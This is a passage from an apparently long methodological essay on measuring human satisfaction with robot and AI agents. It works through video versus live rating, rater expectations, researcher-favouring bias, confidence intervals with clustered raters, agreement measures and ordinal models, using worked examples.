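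The larger samples make scores more precise. If raters vary equally in both settings, the average of 385 online ratings has about a quarter of the random error of the average of 26 live ratings. A larger sample of raters reduces the error from differences between raters, but not from differences between rollouts or from anything the camera distorts.

Video also gives everyone the same thing to judge. Hasan, Lee and colleagues (*M2HRI*, 2026) chose recorded videos for this reason when 105 people evaluated conversations between a person and two small humanoids. In a live study, the robots' movements and timing would have varied between participants. The researchers argue that with recordings, differences in the ratings must come from what they changed on purpose, such as whether the robots coordinated who should speak.

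This argument is only partly right, because the same fixed videos cause the first problem. Language models decide what these robots say, so another recording of the same system could have gone better or worse. If each version has only one video, a difference in ratings could come from the coordination or from a lucky recording. Showing every rater the same several recordings of each version keeps the material identical across raters and makes the result depend less on how any one recording went.

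Unlike live viewing, video also lets raters replay a moment, see two agents side by side in random order, and judge a dangerous failure from a safe distance. Raters watching video can still notice things that a formula misses. In the *ICPL* jumping task, many early policies got the humanoid off the ground by lifting one leg and pushing off with the other. A volunteer preferred a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs, even though it didn't leave the ground. After five or six rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and jumping much more like a person.

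### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for sampling noise is to record many rollouts and draw the videos at random. Recording 80 rollouts each of the 60% and 80% policies gives 160 videos. If each lasts 20 seconds, they take 53 minutes to watch in total, and 16 raters could watch ten each. How many people should rate each video depends on how much raters differ and how much videos differ. In simulation, the extra rollouts usually take little time. On a real robot, 160 rollouts take eight hours at three minutes each, including resetting the scene.

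*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) describes a fairly thorough version. The researchers compared two ways of producing robot movements on 11 tasks, using 15 clips of each method per task. They paired the clips at random three times, never repeating a pair, and at least six of the ten participants judged each clip. This implies at least 990 comparisons, or about 99 per participant.

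However, all of the clips showed successful runs. That was reasonable for this experiment, because the researchers wanted to know how good the movements were as examples for training other robots. In a satisfaction survey, leaving out failures can reverse the result. Suppose people rate policy A's successes 4.5 and policy B's 4.2, and give every failure 1.5. On successful runs, A wins. But if A succeeds 60% of the time and B 80%, the averages over all runs are

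A: 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.30, and B: 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 3.66.

A survey should therefore show failures in proportion to how often they happen. Choosing videos at random does this on average, but five random videos of policy B will contain no failures 33% of the time. Choosing exactly four successes and one failure avoids this, but only works if the coded success condition correctly identifies which runs failed. When that condition is in doubt, it is safer to show more videos, chosen at random.

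Fixed cameras deal with part of the second problem. Researchers should film every agent from the same positions, play the clips at normal speed, and let each clip run for a few seconds after the robot has finished. Two views at right angles would have revealed the false grasp. Adding a second view makes the survey longer if raters watch the views one after the other, or the pictures smaller if the views appear together. A "can't tell" option is easy to add, and researchers can use those answers to find the videos that need a better angle.

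The most expensive remedy is to have some people rate the robot live. A live rollout can't be repeated exactly, so the researcher should record it and show the recording to the video raters, as Tsoi and colleagues did. Both groups then rate the same rollouts, so a lucky run can't explain any difference between their ratings.

The live ratings can also correct the video score. Suppose 400 people give the robot an average of 4.1 on video, and another 25 rate it both live and on video, with half of them seeing the video first. If those 25 people's live ratings are 0.3 points lower on average than their video ratings, the corrected score is 3.8. The size of the smaller group limits how precise this correction can be. If the difference between live and video ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point across people, the correction has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2, so the corrected score is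 uncertain by about 0.4 points either way.

This correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the videos. If live and video ratings have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of *r*, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*), which is smaller than σ² only when *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is below 0.5, the 25 live ratings alone would give a more precise estimate than the corrected score from 425 people. Researchers can estimate *r* with a small pilot before paying for the large video survey.

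## How much of a rating comes from what the rater expected?

Raters start with some idea of what robots can do, whether they watch one live or on video. Suppose an arm sets a ball on the rim of a bin and it rolls off. Someone who has seen clips of robots doing backflips may be disappointed, while someone who doubted that the arm would even find the ball may be impressed. Both saw the same behaviour, so the difference between their ratings comes from their expectations.

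### Expectation-confirmation theory

The best-known account of how expectations affect satisfaction is *expectation-confirmation theory*, which Richard Oliver developed in a 1977 paper and in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980). In this theory, *expectations* are what a person thinks beforehand that a product will be like, and *perceived performance* is how well they think it did. *Disconfirmation* is the gap between the two, which is positive if the product did better than expected and negative if worse. *Satisfaction* rises with both perceived performance and disconfirmation.

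An invented formula shows how this could work. Let *P* be perceived performance and *E* the expectation, both on a five-point scale, and let satisfaction be

*S* = *P* + 0.5 × (*P* − *E*).

If performance is 3, a rater who expected 2 gives 3.5, and a rater who expected 4 gives 2.5.

Expectations can also reverse a ranking. The formula simplifies to *S* = 1.5*P* − 0.5*E*, so the worse of two robots scores higher whenever people expected more of the better one and the gap in expectations is more than three times the gap in performance. For example, a heavily advertised robot that performs at 4 when people expected 5 scores 3.5, while an obscure robot that performs at 3.5 when people expected 3 scores 3.75.

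In the account so far, high expectations lower a rating by raising the standard for comparison. Expectations can also change what people see. A rater may overlook a wobble if they expect a graceful robot, or notice only the wobble if they expect a clumsy one. Psychologists call this shift in perception towards the expectation *assimilation*, and a shift away from it *contrast*.

Both can happen at once. Let *T* be how well the robot would seem to do if the rater had no expectations, and suppose that perception moves a fraction *a* of the way from *T* to *E*:

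*P* = *T* + *a*(*E* − *T*).

With *T* = 3 and the same formula for satisfaction, the ratings are:

| Pull on perception (*a*) | Rater who expected 2 | Rater who expected 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.75 | 3.25 |

The two effects cancel exactly in the middle row, so expectations can affect raters even when a study finds that they made no difference to satisfaction.

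One way to study disconfirmation is to ask people for *E* beforehand and *P* afterwards, then test whether *P* − *E* predicts satisfaction. This difference score has three faults. Subtraction adds error. A person who predicted a terrible robot and got one has the same score, zero, as a person who predicted a superb robot and got one. The difference can also appear to matter when it doesn't. If satisfaction depended only on *P*, and expectations varied just as much as *P* but had no influence, satisfaction would still have a correlation of 0.71 with *P* − *E*, because *P* is part of the difference.

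A better method is to keep the two answers separate and estimate a weight for each. Viswanath Venkatesh and Sandeep Goyal (2010) extended this in *Expectation disconfirmation and technology adoption* with polynomial models. These add squared terms and the product of *P* and *E*, so they can detect patterns such as a large surprise having a disproportionately large effect on the rating.

### What people want and what they predict

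"Expect" can refer to what a person wants or what they predict. Someone who tells a robot arm "I expect you to put the ball in the left-hand bin" is saying what they want, while "I expect the arm will drop it" is a prediction. Satisfaction should reflect what the person wants. If they ask for the left-hand bin and the arm uses the right-hand one, a low rating is correct even if they had predicted that the arm would fail.

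Raters' expectations vary so much that they make scores hard to compare. AIhub, a website about AI research, describes a study in which a representative sample of Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ______". They gave more than 12,000 answers over 12 months in 2023 and 2024, and the common ones ranged from a genie to an animal. People with such different ideas of AI will probably not be equally impressed by a robotic arm that sorts fruit.

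Predictions also change over time. If people predict 3 and a robot performs at 4, the formula above gives it a score of 4.5. A few years later, people are used to such robots and predict 4, so the same robot scores 4. Anyone who reads the two scores as a trend would think the robot had got worse.

Sometimes a rating should reflect what the rater expected. If a manufacturer promises that a robot will clear the table by six o'clock and the owner invites guests on that basis, breaking the promise harms the owner. A survey about the product as sold should measure that harm, but a survey that compares two policies shouldn't.

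### The chain with the spinning ball

The two kinds of expectation are hard to separate in practice, as one chain in the ROSETTA survey shows. The chain began with the arm pushing a ball to a target, and the rater then made four requests. The scores measure the change since the previous video, with 50 as neutral.

| Step | Request | What the arm did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push the ball as far right as the robot can | Pushed it all the way to the right | 87.5 |
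| 2 | Push it with the best spin the robot can manage | Spun it sideways and pushed it to the right | 75 |
| 3 | Try using the gripper just to rotate the ball | Pushed it to the right of the target while rotating it sideways | 50 |
| 4 | Stop pushing, and make the ball spin in place | Slowly rotated it by twisting the gripper | 100 |

The rater said the second result "was not complete" but praised the effort and added, "It was a hard task." A score of 75 means they were clearly more satisfied than before, even though they hadn't got what they asked for. They may have expected little from a hard task, so a partial success was a pleasant surprise. Or they may have judged only the change since the last video, in which the ball hardly needed to spin.

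The top score at the end is similarly ambiguous. The rater may have given it only because the arm finally did what they wanted. But the arm did so slowly, after two attempts that fell short, and the same video might have scored less if it had come second. The third step doesn't help settle this, because the language model misinterpreted the request as asking for rotation *towards the target*, so the arm had the wrong goal. The survey had no question about what the rater thought the arm could do. Srivastava and colleagues also chose this chain as an example of success.

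The first two requests also asked only for what the robot could do ("as far as the robot is able to" and "the best spinning motion it can do"), so a robot can satisfy them completely while achieving very little.

In another chain, the rater wanted the arm to let go of the ball in the bin. The arm failed, and failed again when the rater asked for the ball to go in the corner. The rater then wrote, "It seems that's not going to work," and asked the arm to put the ball straight down into the corner. A prediction about the arm had changed what the rater asked for.

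The instructions had a similar effect. The researchers asked raters to accept some jitter and discouraged them from asking the arm to let go of things in short tasks, because the system had trouble learning this. They also ruled out requests that depended on history, such as pausing above the ball before continuing down. They report that raters hardly ever asked for two goals at once, because the raters quickly saw that this was unrealistic. All of this was sensible for testing what the system could do, but it meant that the average left out requests that would have scored low.

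### Experiments that change only the expectation

Researchers can measure the effect of expectations by giving everybody the same system and telling them different things about it. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) did this with two robotic pets, a dinosaur called Pleo and a dog called AIBO. They set high or low expectations for 24 people, and each person met one of the robots.

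In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested an assistant that highlights meeting requests in emails. They fixed its accuracy at 50% because people in earlier tests had expected about 75%. Participants worked through 20 emails with one of two versions. Both versions made ten errors, but eight were missed requests in one and eight were false alarms in the other. Some participants went straight to the task. Others first saw a dial showing the 50% accuracy, examples of the assistant's decisions, or a slider for trading missed requests against false alarms.

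Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, hired people to pose as a chatbot that books trips. Participants first read that the bot was modelled on a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant, while a control group read no description. The people posing as the bot didn't know which description, if any, each participant had read. The researchers dropped 13 participants who suspected they were talking to a human and analysed the remaining 140.

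Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023) had participants talk to the same conversational AI after each had read that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*).

The most recent experiment tested the effect of labelling a product "new". Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, had 48 people each use pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots. The two products in a pair worked identically but differed in whether they were labelled "old" or "new", and in details such as colour and font, which the researchers balanced across participants.

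| Experiment | Comparison | Result | Effect of higher expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paepcke and Takayama | Low or high expectations of a robotic pet | Low: less disappointment, and a better opinion of its competence | Lower ratings |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, mostly missed requests | Prepared for errors or not | Satisfaction 4.43 or 3.86 out of 7 | Lower ratings, but uncertain |
| Kocielnik and colleagues, mostly false alarms | Prepared for errors or not | Satisfaction 5.52 or 5.85 out of 7, not a significant difference | None detected |
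| Khadpe and colleagues, competence | Modest or impressive description | Usability 4.02 or 3.58 out of 5; intention to adopt 4.25 or 3.42 | Lower ratings |
| Khadpe and colleagues, warmth | Cold or warm description | Willingness to cooperate 3.85 or 4.23 out of 5 | Higher ratings |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Belief in a caring motive or not | Caring: more trustworthy, more empathetic, better-performing | Higher ratings |
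| Ma and colleagues | "Old" or "new" label | Up to 77% preferred "new"; ratings of the search engine up to 7.1% higher | Higher ratings |

Khadpe and colleagues report enough detail to estimate the size of the contrast effect. Before the chat, people who had read an impressive description of the agent expected a usability of 3.10, compared with 2.41 for those who had read a modest one. After the chat, the first group rated its usability 0.44 points lower than the second group did. Each extra point of expectation therefore lowered the rating by about 0.44 / 0.69 = 0.64 points, slightly more than the 0.5 in the invented formula. This assumes that the descriptions affected ratings only by changing expected usability. They may have had other effects, since people might find an agent described as a toddler endearing.

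Khadpe and colleagues attribute the result to people being less forgiving of mistakes by an agent they expect to be competent. But the agent exceeded expectations on average in both groups, rising from 3.10 to 3.58 among people who read the impressive description and from 2.41 to 4.02 in the other group. The first group seems to have had a smaller pleasant surprise rather than a disappointment.

In a second study, Khadpe and colleagues compared five descriptions ranging from a toddler to a trained professional, with about 20 people per description. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler and between 3.35 and 3.55 for the young student, the recent graduate and the professional. Only a very low expectation made much difference, so a straight-line formula is too simple.

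Kocielnik and colleagues' satisfaction result is weaker than reported. They give a *p*-value of 0.05 for the version that mostly missed requests, but the test's reported degrees of freedom imply about 165 people, and the two groups contained 81. With 81 people and the published standard deviations, a standard *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.2. Their measure of acceptance, which averages five questions such as whether people would use or recommend the assistant, has better support. It was 5.23 out of 7 with preparation and 4.56 without, and the same test gives a *p*-value of about 0.04.

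They argue that preparing people helped only with the version that missed requests because only that version fell well short of what people expected. People estimated its accuracy at 58% and that of the version with false alarms at 71%, close to the 75% in the earlier tests. This explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with Khadpe and colleagues' finding that low expectations raise ratings even when the agent does better than expected. The group that used the false-alarm version without preparation had only 21 people, so the experiment could also have missed a real effect of preparation on that version's ratings.

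### When expectations raise ratings and when they lower them

Most of these experiments fit the idea that high expectations lower ratings when people can easily check the result and raise them when they can't. People can easily see that an assistant has missed a meeting request, but it is much harder to check whether a chatbot has good motives or which of two identical search engines is better, so they fall back on what they heard beforehand. If this is right, contrast should affect ratings of whether a robot put the ball in the bin, and assimilation should affect ratings of whether it moved with care. But none of these experiments tested this idea directly, and some evidence goes against it. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work by Raita and Oulasvirta in which people rated a system as more usable after reading a good review of it.

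The evidence for assimilation also varies in strength. In the pair with the strongest effect, about 37 of Ma and colleagues' 48 participants preferred the "new" version, far more than chance would explain. The main result of Pataranutaporn and colleagues is weaker evidence because it compares people by what they came to *believe* about the AI's motives. Someone may have decided that the AI cared because they enjoyed the conversation, so the experience could have partly shaped the belief.

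Only Paepcke and Takayama tested robots. With 12 people per level of expectation, they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. Their result agrees with that of the larger chatbot study, but it is a poor basis for predicting the size of the effect for a robot arm.

A robot's appearance also sets expectations. In *MUFaSAA Dataset*, Dennler, Ruan and colleagues divide these into expectations about how well a robot does its job and about how naturally people can interact with it. *Warning: This Robot is Not What it Seems!* gives the example of people who assume that a humanoid can hold a conversation and are disappointed when they notice its limits. A survey that compares a humanoid with a plain arm on the same task therefore also compares what people expected of each robot.

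### Favouring the researcher's own system

Raters can also guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Psychologists use the term *demand characteristics* for anything in a study that reveals the researcher's hypothesis. Participants may adjust their answers to fit that hypothesis, even if their perception hasn't changed. For example, a rater may see that two robots are equally good but say, out of politeness, that the researcher's is better.

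Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured this in 450 short interviews in Bangalore. An interviewer played a 21-second music video on each of two identical phones, said that one "uses my new player", and asked which looked better or whether they looked the same. The two clips were identical in one experiment, while in another the interviewer's clip had a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Each group had 50 men, and the table shows how many preferred each clip.

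| Who answered | Who asked | Identical clips | Interviewer's clip was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | Foreign researcher with a translator | 35 to 7 | 27 to 19 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Local researcher | 19 to 9 | 18 to 29 |
| University students | Foreign researcher | 25 to 11 | 10 to 38 |
| University students | Local researcher | 24 to 14 | Not tested |

When the interviewer claimed neither clip as their own, only 4 of 50 drivers and 1 of 50 students preferred the worse one, so the damage Dell and colleagues had done to it was obvious. Yet more than half of the drivers who spoke to the foreign researcher still chose it.

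Across all four groups, raters preferred the interviewer's clip to an identical one by 103 to 41. On the Bradley-Terry scale for pairwise comparisons, that is a gap of ln(103/41), or 0.92. If raters in a robot study know which policy belongs to the researchers and prefer it by 72 to 28, bias of this size could account for the whole lead.

The bias is probably smaller in most robot surveys. An anonymous online rater doesn't have to face the inventor, and the students, whose social status was closer to the interviewers', were much harder to sway. The phrase "my new player" also combines two influences, "my" and "new", and Ma and colleagues' experiment suggests that "new" alone would have won some votes. But "new" can't explain the differences between interviewers, because everyone heard the same phrase.

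ROSETTA's raters couldn't avoid either influence, because they knew that each new video showed an arm retrained on their own request. A study could measure the effect by occasionally showing raters a fresh rollout of the old policy as though the arm had been retrained, then telling them about it at the end. If 30% of raters said they were more satisfied after these dummy videos, readers would know to compare the 86% with 30%, not zero.

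### Reducing the effect of expectations

The easiest remedy is to hide which system is which from the raters, as RoboArena did with its evaluators. This removes the effects of a "new" label and of knowing whose system it is. It works better if the person running the session doesn't know either, since they could give it away by accident. But raters can still be influenced by a robot's appearance and by their opinion of robots in general. Hiding the names also doesn't suit a survey that follows one person and one robot through a series of requests.

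A neutral introduction avoids phrases such as "our improved robot", but people who read nothing about a system still have expectations of it. Khadpe and colleagues' control group expected a usability of 2.99, nearly as high as the group that read an impressive description. Telling people how accurate a system is only partly corrects their expectations. In another of Kocielnik and colleagues' experiments, people who saw the dial showing 50% accuracy still estimated the assistant's accuracy at about 68% on average, compared with 79% for those who didn't see it. Using the same introduction for every agent keeps the comparison fair, even if the scores are too high or too low overall.

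Modest introductions seem to raise ratings, so a researcher who describes their own chatbot as a toddler and the rival as a professional would have an unfair advantage. For a company, modesty would be a poor strategy because it seems to put people off trying the product. When Khadpe and colleagues asked 80 other people how likely they were to try a chatbot, the average was 2.95 out of 5 for the impressive descriptions and 1.5 for the modest ones.

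Showing all raters the same few reference clips before they rate anything addresses the differences between them more directly. The clips might show a failure, a clumsy success and a good run, so that raters have a similar idea of what is possible. In the invented formula, if raters' predictions have a standard deviation of 1 point, they add 0.5 points of variation to the ratings, and clips that halve the spread of predictions would cut this to 0.25. The clips also affect the overall level of the ratings, because ordinary robots will look worse if the good run is superb. Researchers who want to compare scores over several years should therefore use the same clips throughout.

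Asking raters for a prediction beforehand lets researchers see how expectations affect ratings, though it doesn't remove the effect. A rater who has just typed a request could also answer "How likely is the robot to manage this, from 0% to 100%?" This takes a few seconds and keeps the prediction separate from the request, which already records what the rater wants. Researchers could then check whether raters who predicted 20% gave higher ratings than those who predicted 90% after watching the same result. However, the question may make raters think about the gap between prediction and result. Khadpe and colleagues asked about expectations before the chat, but for this reason avoided asking afterwards whether the agent had met them. Asking only a randomly chosen half of the raters for a prediction would show whether the question changes their answers.

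With repeated use, people learn what the robot can do. Suppose a rater's prediction moves halfway to the robot's performance of 3 after each session. Under the invented formula, someone who first predicted 4 gives ratings of 2.5, 2.75 and 2.88, while someone who first predicted 2 gives 3.5, 3.25 and 3.13. Real expectations may change more slowly. Khadpe and colleagues cite research in which expectations still affected people's evaluations after weeks of using a service.

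Experience can also change what people ask for. Khadpe and colleagues describe interviews with users who repeatedly ran into the limits of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and then used them only for menial tasks. Their satisfaction could rise over time simply because they had stopped asking for anything difficult. A long-running survey can guard against this by recording what people request and having every rater judge a few fixed tasks at the start and again at the end.

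## How certain is a satisfaction score?

Raters expect different things and rollouts turn out differently, so a second survey of the same agent would give a somewhat different score. A *confidence interval* is a range that allows for this variation. If researchers repeated a survey many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The ROSETTA survey's headline figure is 86% of 116 requests, and the width of its interval depends mostly on what one assumes about the five raters.

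### If all the answers were independent

A figure of 86% means about 100 yes answers out of 116. The textbook 95% interval for a share *p* of *n* answers is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here gives 80% to 92%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this formula on simulated language-model exams where the true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula is also unreliable for shares near 0% or 100%. If ten out of ten raters are satisfied, for example, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%.

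Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which with *z* = 1.96 runs between

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For ten out of ten, this method gives an interval of 72% to 100%. For 100 out of 116, it gives 79% to 91%. A Bayesian interval that starts with every value equally likely gives the same result for 100 out of 116, to the nearest percentage point.

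Scores from smaller groups are much less certain. In the short chains, 18 of the raters' 20 answers were yes after the first request and 16 of 20 after the second. The Wilson intervals are 70% to 97% and 58% to 92%, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

The uncertainty in the satisfaction score is harder to judge because it depends on how widely the individual scores are spread, but it has an upper limit. Scores between 0 and 100 that average 79 have a standard deviation of at most √(79 × 21), or about 41, the value if every respondent gave either 0 or 100. With 116 independent answers, the margin of error is therefore at most 7.4 points either way.

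### Five people gave all the answers

The 116 answers are not independent, because each rater gave about 23 of them. An easily pleased rater will say yes more often than others, whatever the robot does. Statisticians measure this dependence with the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the correlation between two answers from the same rater.

Suppose each answer has variance σ², and a rater gives *m* answers. The variance of that rater's average contains *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by *m*²:

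(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The part in square brackets is the *design effect*, the ratio of the variance to what it would be if the answers were independent. With *m* = 23 and ρ = 0.1, it is 1 + 22 × 0.1 = 3.2. The 116 answers then carry as much information as about 36 independent ones (116 / 3.2), and the Wilson interval widens to 72–94%.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. It corresponds to raters whose personal rates of saying yes have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so that one person might be more satisfied after 75% of requests and another after 97%. That seems plausible, but other values are too:

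| Assumed ρ | Effective number of answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 79% to 91% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 75% to 93% |
| 0.1 | 36 | 72% to 94% |
| 0.25 | 18 | 64% to 96% |

The calculation also assumes that each rater made the same number of requests. If one rater had made half of them and the other four had split the rest equally, the effective number at ρ = 0.1 would fall from 36 to about 26.

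Collecting more requests from the same people would help only a little. At ρ = 0.1, even a million requests from five raters would leave a margin of error of almost 10 points, because the survey would still reflect only five people's standards.

A researcher with the individual answers could estimate the clustering instead of assuming it, but five raters are too few for a reliable estimate. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, explain that standard errors tend to be too small, sometimes much too small, when there are few clusters. A common precaution is to replace the 1.96 in the formula with a larger number (2.78 for five clusters), but they warn that this often isn't cautious enough. They give no safe minimum. The usual method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases, but can fail with 200 in bad ones. They describe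 a sample with effectively five clusters as very problematic.

The 35 chains are too fine a level for clustering, because a rater who made several chains applied the same standards to all of them. MacKinnon and colleagues find that clustering too finely leads to serious overconfidence.

All of this matters less to someone who only wants to know how well ROSETTA served those five people. The correction for raters is necessary when readers use the 86% to draw conclusions about other users, as most will.

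Studies of text systems suggest that ignoring repeated raters has a large effect on statistical significance. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between a good AI model and a copy with 30% of its answers scrambled. In one dataset, 123 people had each labelled the same 350 conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 without accounting for who gave each rating, and 0.045 after accounting for it. In another dataset, people had labelled online comments in batches of 20. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

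### More raters or more videos?

Videos can be clusters as well, since everyone who watches a lucky rollout will tend to rate it highly. One can think of a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = policy's average + rater's leniency + video's luck + residual.

The residual is whatever remains, such as one rater's particular dislike of one video, or a slip. Suppose the variances on a five-point scale are 0.3 for raters, 0.4 for videos and 0.5 for the residual. (These numbers are invented, and they imply a ρ of 0.3/1.2 = 0.25 for ratings of different videos by one rater.) If *R* raters each watch the same *V* videos, the standard error of the average is

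√(0.3/*R* + 0.4/*V* + 0.5/(*R* × *V*)).

Fifty ratings can therefore be worth very different amounts:

| How the 50 ratings are divided | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 50 raters, all watching one video | 0.64 |
| 1 rater watching 50 videos | 0.56 |
| 10 raters, all watching the same five videos | 0.35 |
| 5 raters, all watching the same ten videos | 0.33 |
| 50 raters, each watching a different video | 0.15 |

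With a single video, the standard error cannot fall below √0.4, or 0.63, however many people rate it, because the remaining noise comes from the video. Likewise, if one person rates every video, adding videos does not remove the noise from that rater.

The last row looks like the obvious choice, but videos cost something too. If every rating comes from a different person, the most economical number of ratings per video is

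√[(cost of a video / cost of a rating) × (0.3 + 0.5) / 0.4].

If a rollout on a real robot takes three minutes and a rating takes 30 seconds, the best number of ratings per video is √(6 × 2), or about 3.5. In simulation, where videos take almost no time to make, one rating per video is enough.

Research on text systems gives mixed advice on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating many documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, on a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item can be more reproducible than fewer. Pandita and colleagues found that the best division depended on the data and the measure, which helps to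 explain the difference. One rating per comment was best for accuracy on the online comments, but the best number was as high as 100 for measures that compare the whole spread of people's answers to a safety question.

A satisfaction survey that only needs an average should therefore spread its ratings over many videos. A survey that aims to find out whether people disagree about a particular behaviour needs many raters for the same video.

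### When raters disagree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters give the same answer, but they will sometimes do so by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

Suppose two people watch the same 100 videos and each says yes to 86 of them. They both say yes to 76, both say no to 4, and disagree about the other 20. They agree on 80%, but two people who each said yes at random 86% of the time would agree on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76%, so kappa is only (0.80 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.17. If each had said yes to half the videos, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A low kappa can therefore mean that nearly all the videos were good, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

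The basic version of kappa also treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. *Krippendorff's alpha*, which has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha, can take the size of the difference into account, and it also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. It is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between ratings of the same video and *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between all pairs of ratings, whichever videos they belong to. Suppose one rater gives four videos 1, 2, 4 and 5, and another gives them 2, 1, 5 and 4. They never agree exactly, and kappa is −0.33. But they are always within one point of each other, so *D*ₒ = 1, while *D*ₑ = 5.71, and alpha is 0.82. For a five-point satisfaction question, alpha is the more sensible description of these two people.

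Neither measure works if only one person rates each video, because there are no pairs of ratings to compare. This is the case for satisfaction in the ROSETTA survey, where only the person who made a request judged the result. Adding a second rater would make the calculation possible, but that person would be judging the result of someone else's request. A better check would be to show the original rater the same video again a few days later, without telling them it is a repeat, and see whether their rating changes.

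Low agreement is sometimes a sign of careless or unqualified raters. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), a paper on evaluating language models, recommends finding them with attention checks and an "exam set" of questions with known answers. These methods suit descriptive questions, such as whether the ball is in the bin.

Satisfaction ratings have no single correct answer. One person may find a fast arm efficient and another may find it stressful, and both can be right about what they want. Pandita and colleagues criticise the common practice of merging three to five labels per item into one, because it treats disagreement as noise when it may reflect real differences in viewpoint. If half the raters give the fast arm a 5 and half give it a 1, the average of 3 matches no one's rating. In that case, the manufacturer would do better to add a speed setting than to look for more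 consistent raters.

Repeated ratings help to separate the two explanations. Raters who differ from each other but give the same answers a week later probably have different tastes, while those who contradict their own earlier answers add noise.

### The dispute over averaging

All the standard errors above for five-point ratings assume that the average is worth calculating. Robotics papers often average single Likert items without justifying it, and they are not unusual in this. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles that mentioned "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that every one that analysed ordered answers treated them as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of teaching slides, puts the count at 68 articles.

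Liddell and Kruschke show that treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers can produce false alarms, hide real differences and even reverse the order of two averages. Their alternative, an *ordered-probit model*, assumes that each rater has an underlying opinion on a continuous scale, that these opinions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and that cut points divide the scale into the answer options.

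With three answer options, one can work out such a model by hand. Suppose 100 people rate each of two agents. We set the cut point between "dissatisfied" and "neutral" at 0, and the one between "neutral" and "satisfied" at 1.

| | Dissatisfied | Neutral | Satisfied | Average, from 1 to 3 | Underlying mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 16 | 15 | 69 | 2.53 | 2.0 |
| Agent D | 1 | 36 | 63 | 2.62 | 1.2 |

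For agent C, 16% of opinions lie below 0, so on a normal curve 0 is one standard deviation below the mean. Another 15% lie between 0 and 1, so 31% are below 1, and 1 is half a standard deviation below the mean. The distance from 0 to 1 is therefore half a standard deviation, so the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is also 2. For agent D, 0 is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean and 1 is 0.33 below it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the mean is about 1.2.

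Agent D has the higher average score, but agent C has the higher estimated mean on the model's underlying scale. C's ratings were mixed, which in the model implies that opinions of C vary widely and that many of its satisfied raters are extremely satisfied. The model's estimate is that 31% of opinions of C are above 3 on the underlying scale, and practically none of the opinions of D are. Raters had no way to report being extremely satisfied, because the top answer was "satisfied". C's lead depends on the assumption that opinions follow a normal curve, which can't be tested with three answer options.

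The average measures something different, so calling it simply wrong would be too strong. A company that wants few unhappy customers would choose D.

Jones (2021) rejects the usual defence of averaging, that ordinary linear models lose little when there are five or more answer options, because recent demonstrations, including Liddell and Kruschke's, have found serious errors. The errors are real, but they don't affect every comparison. If one agent has a larger share of raters at or above every point above the lowest, it has the higher average whatever numbers a researcher gives the points, as long as the numbers keep their order. In the example, D is ahead on "at least neutral" (99% to 84%), while C is ahead on "satisfied" (69% to 63%), so which agent scores higher depends on the method. A researcher can quickly tell from the counts whether a comparison has this problem.

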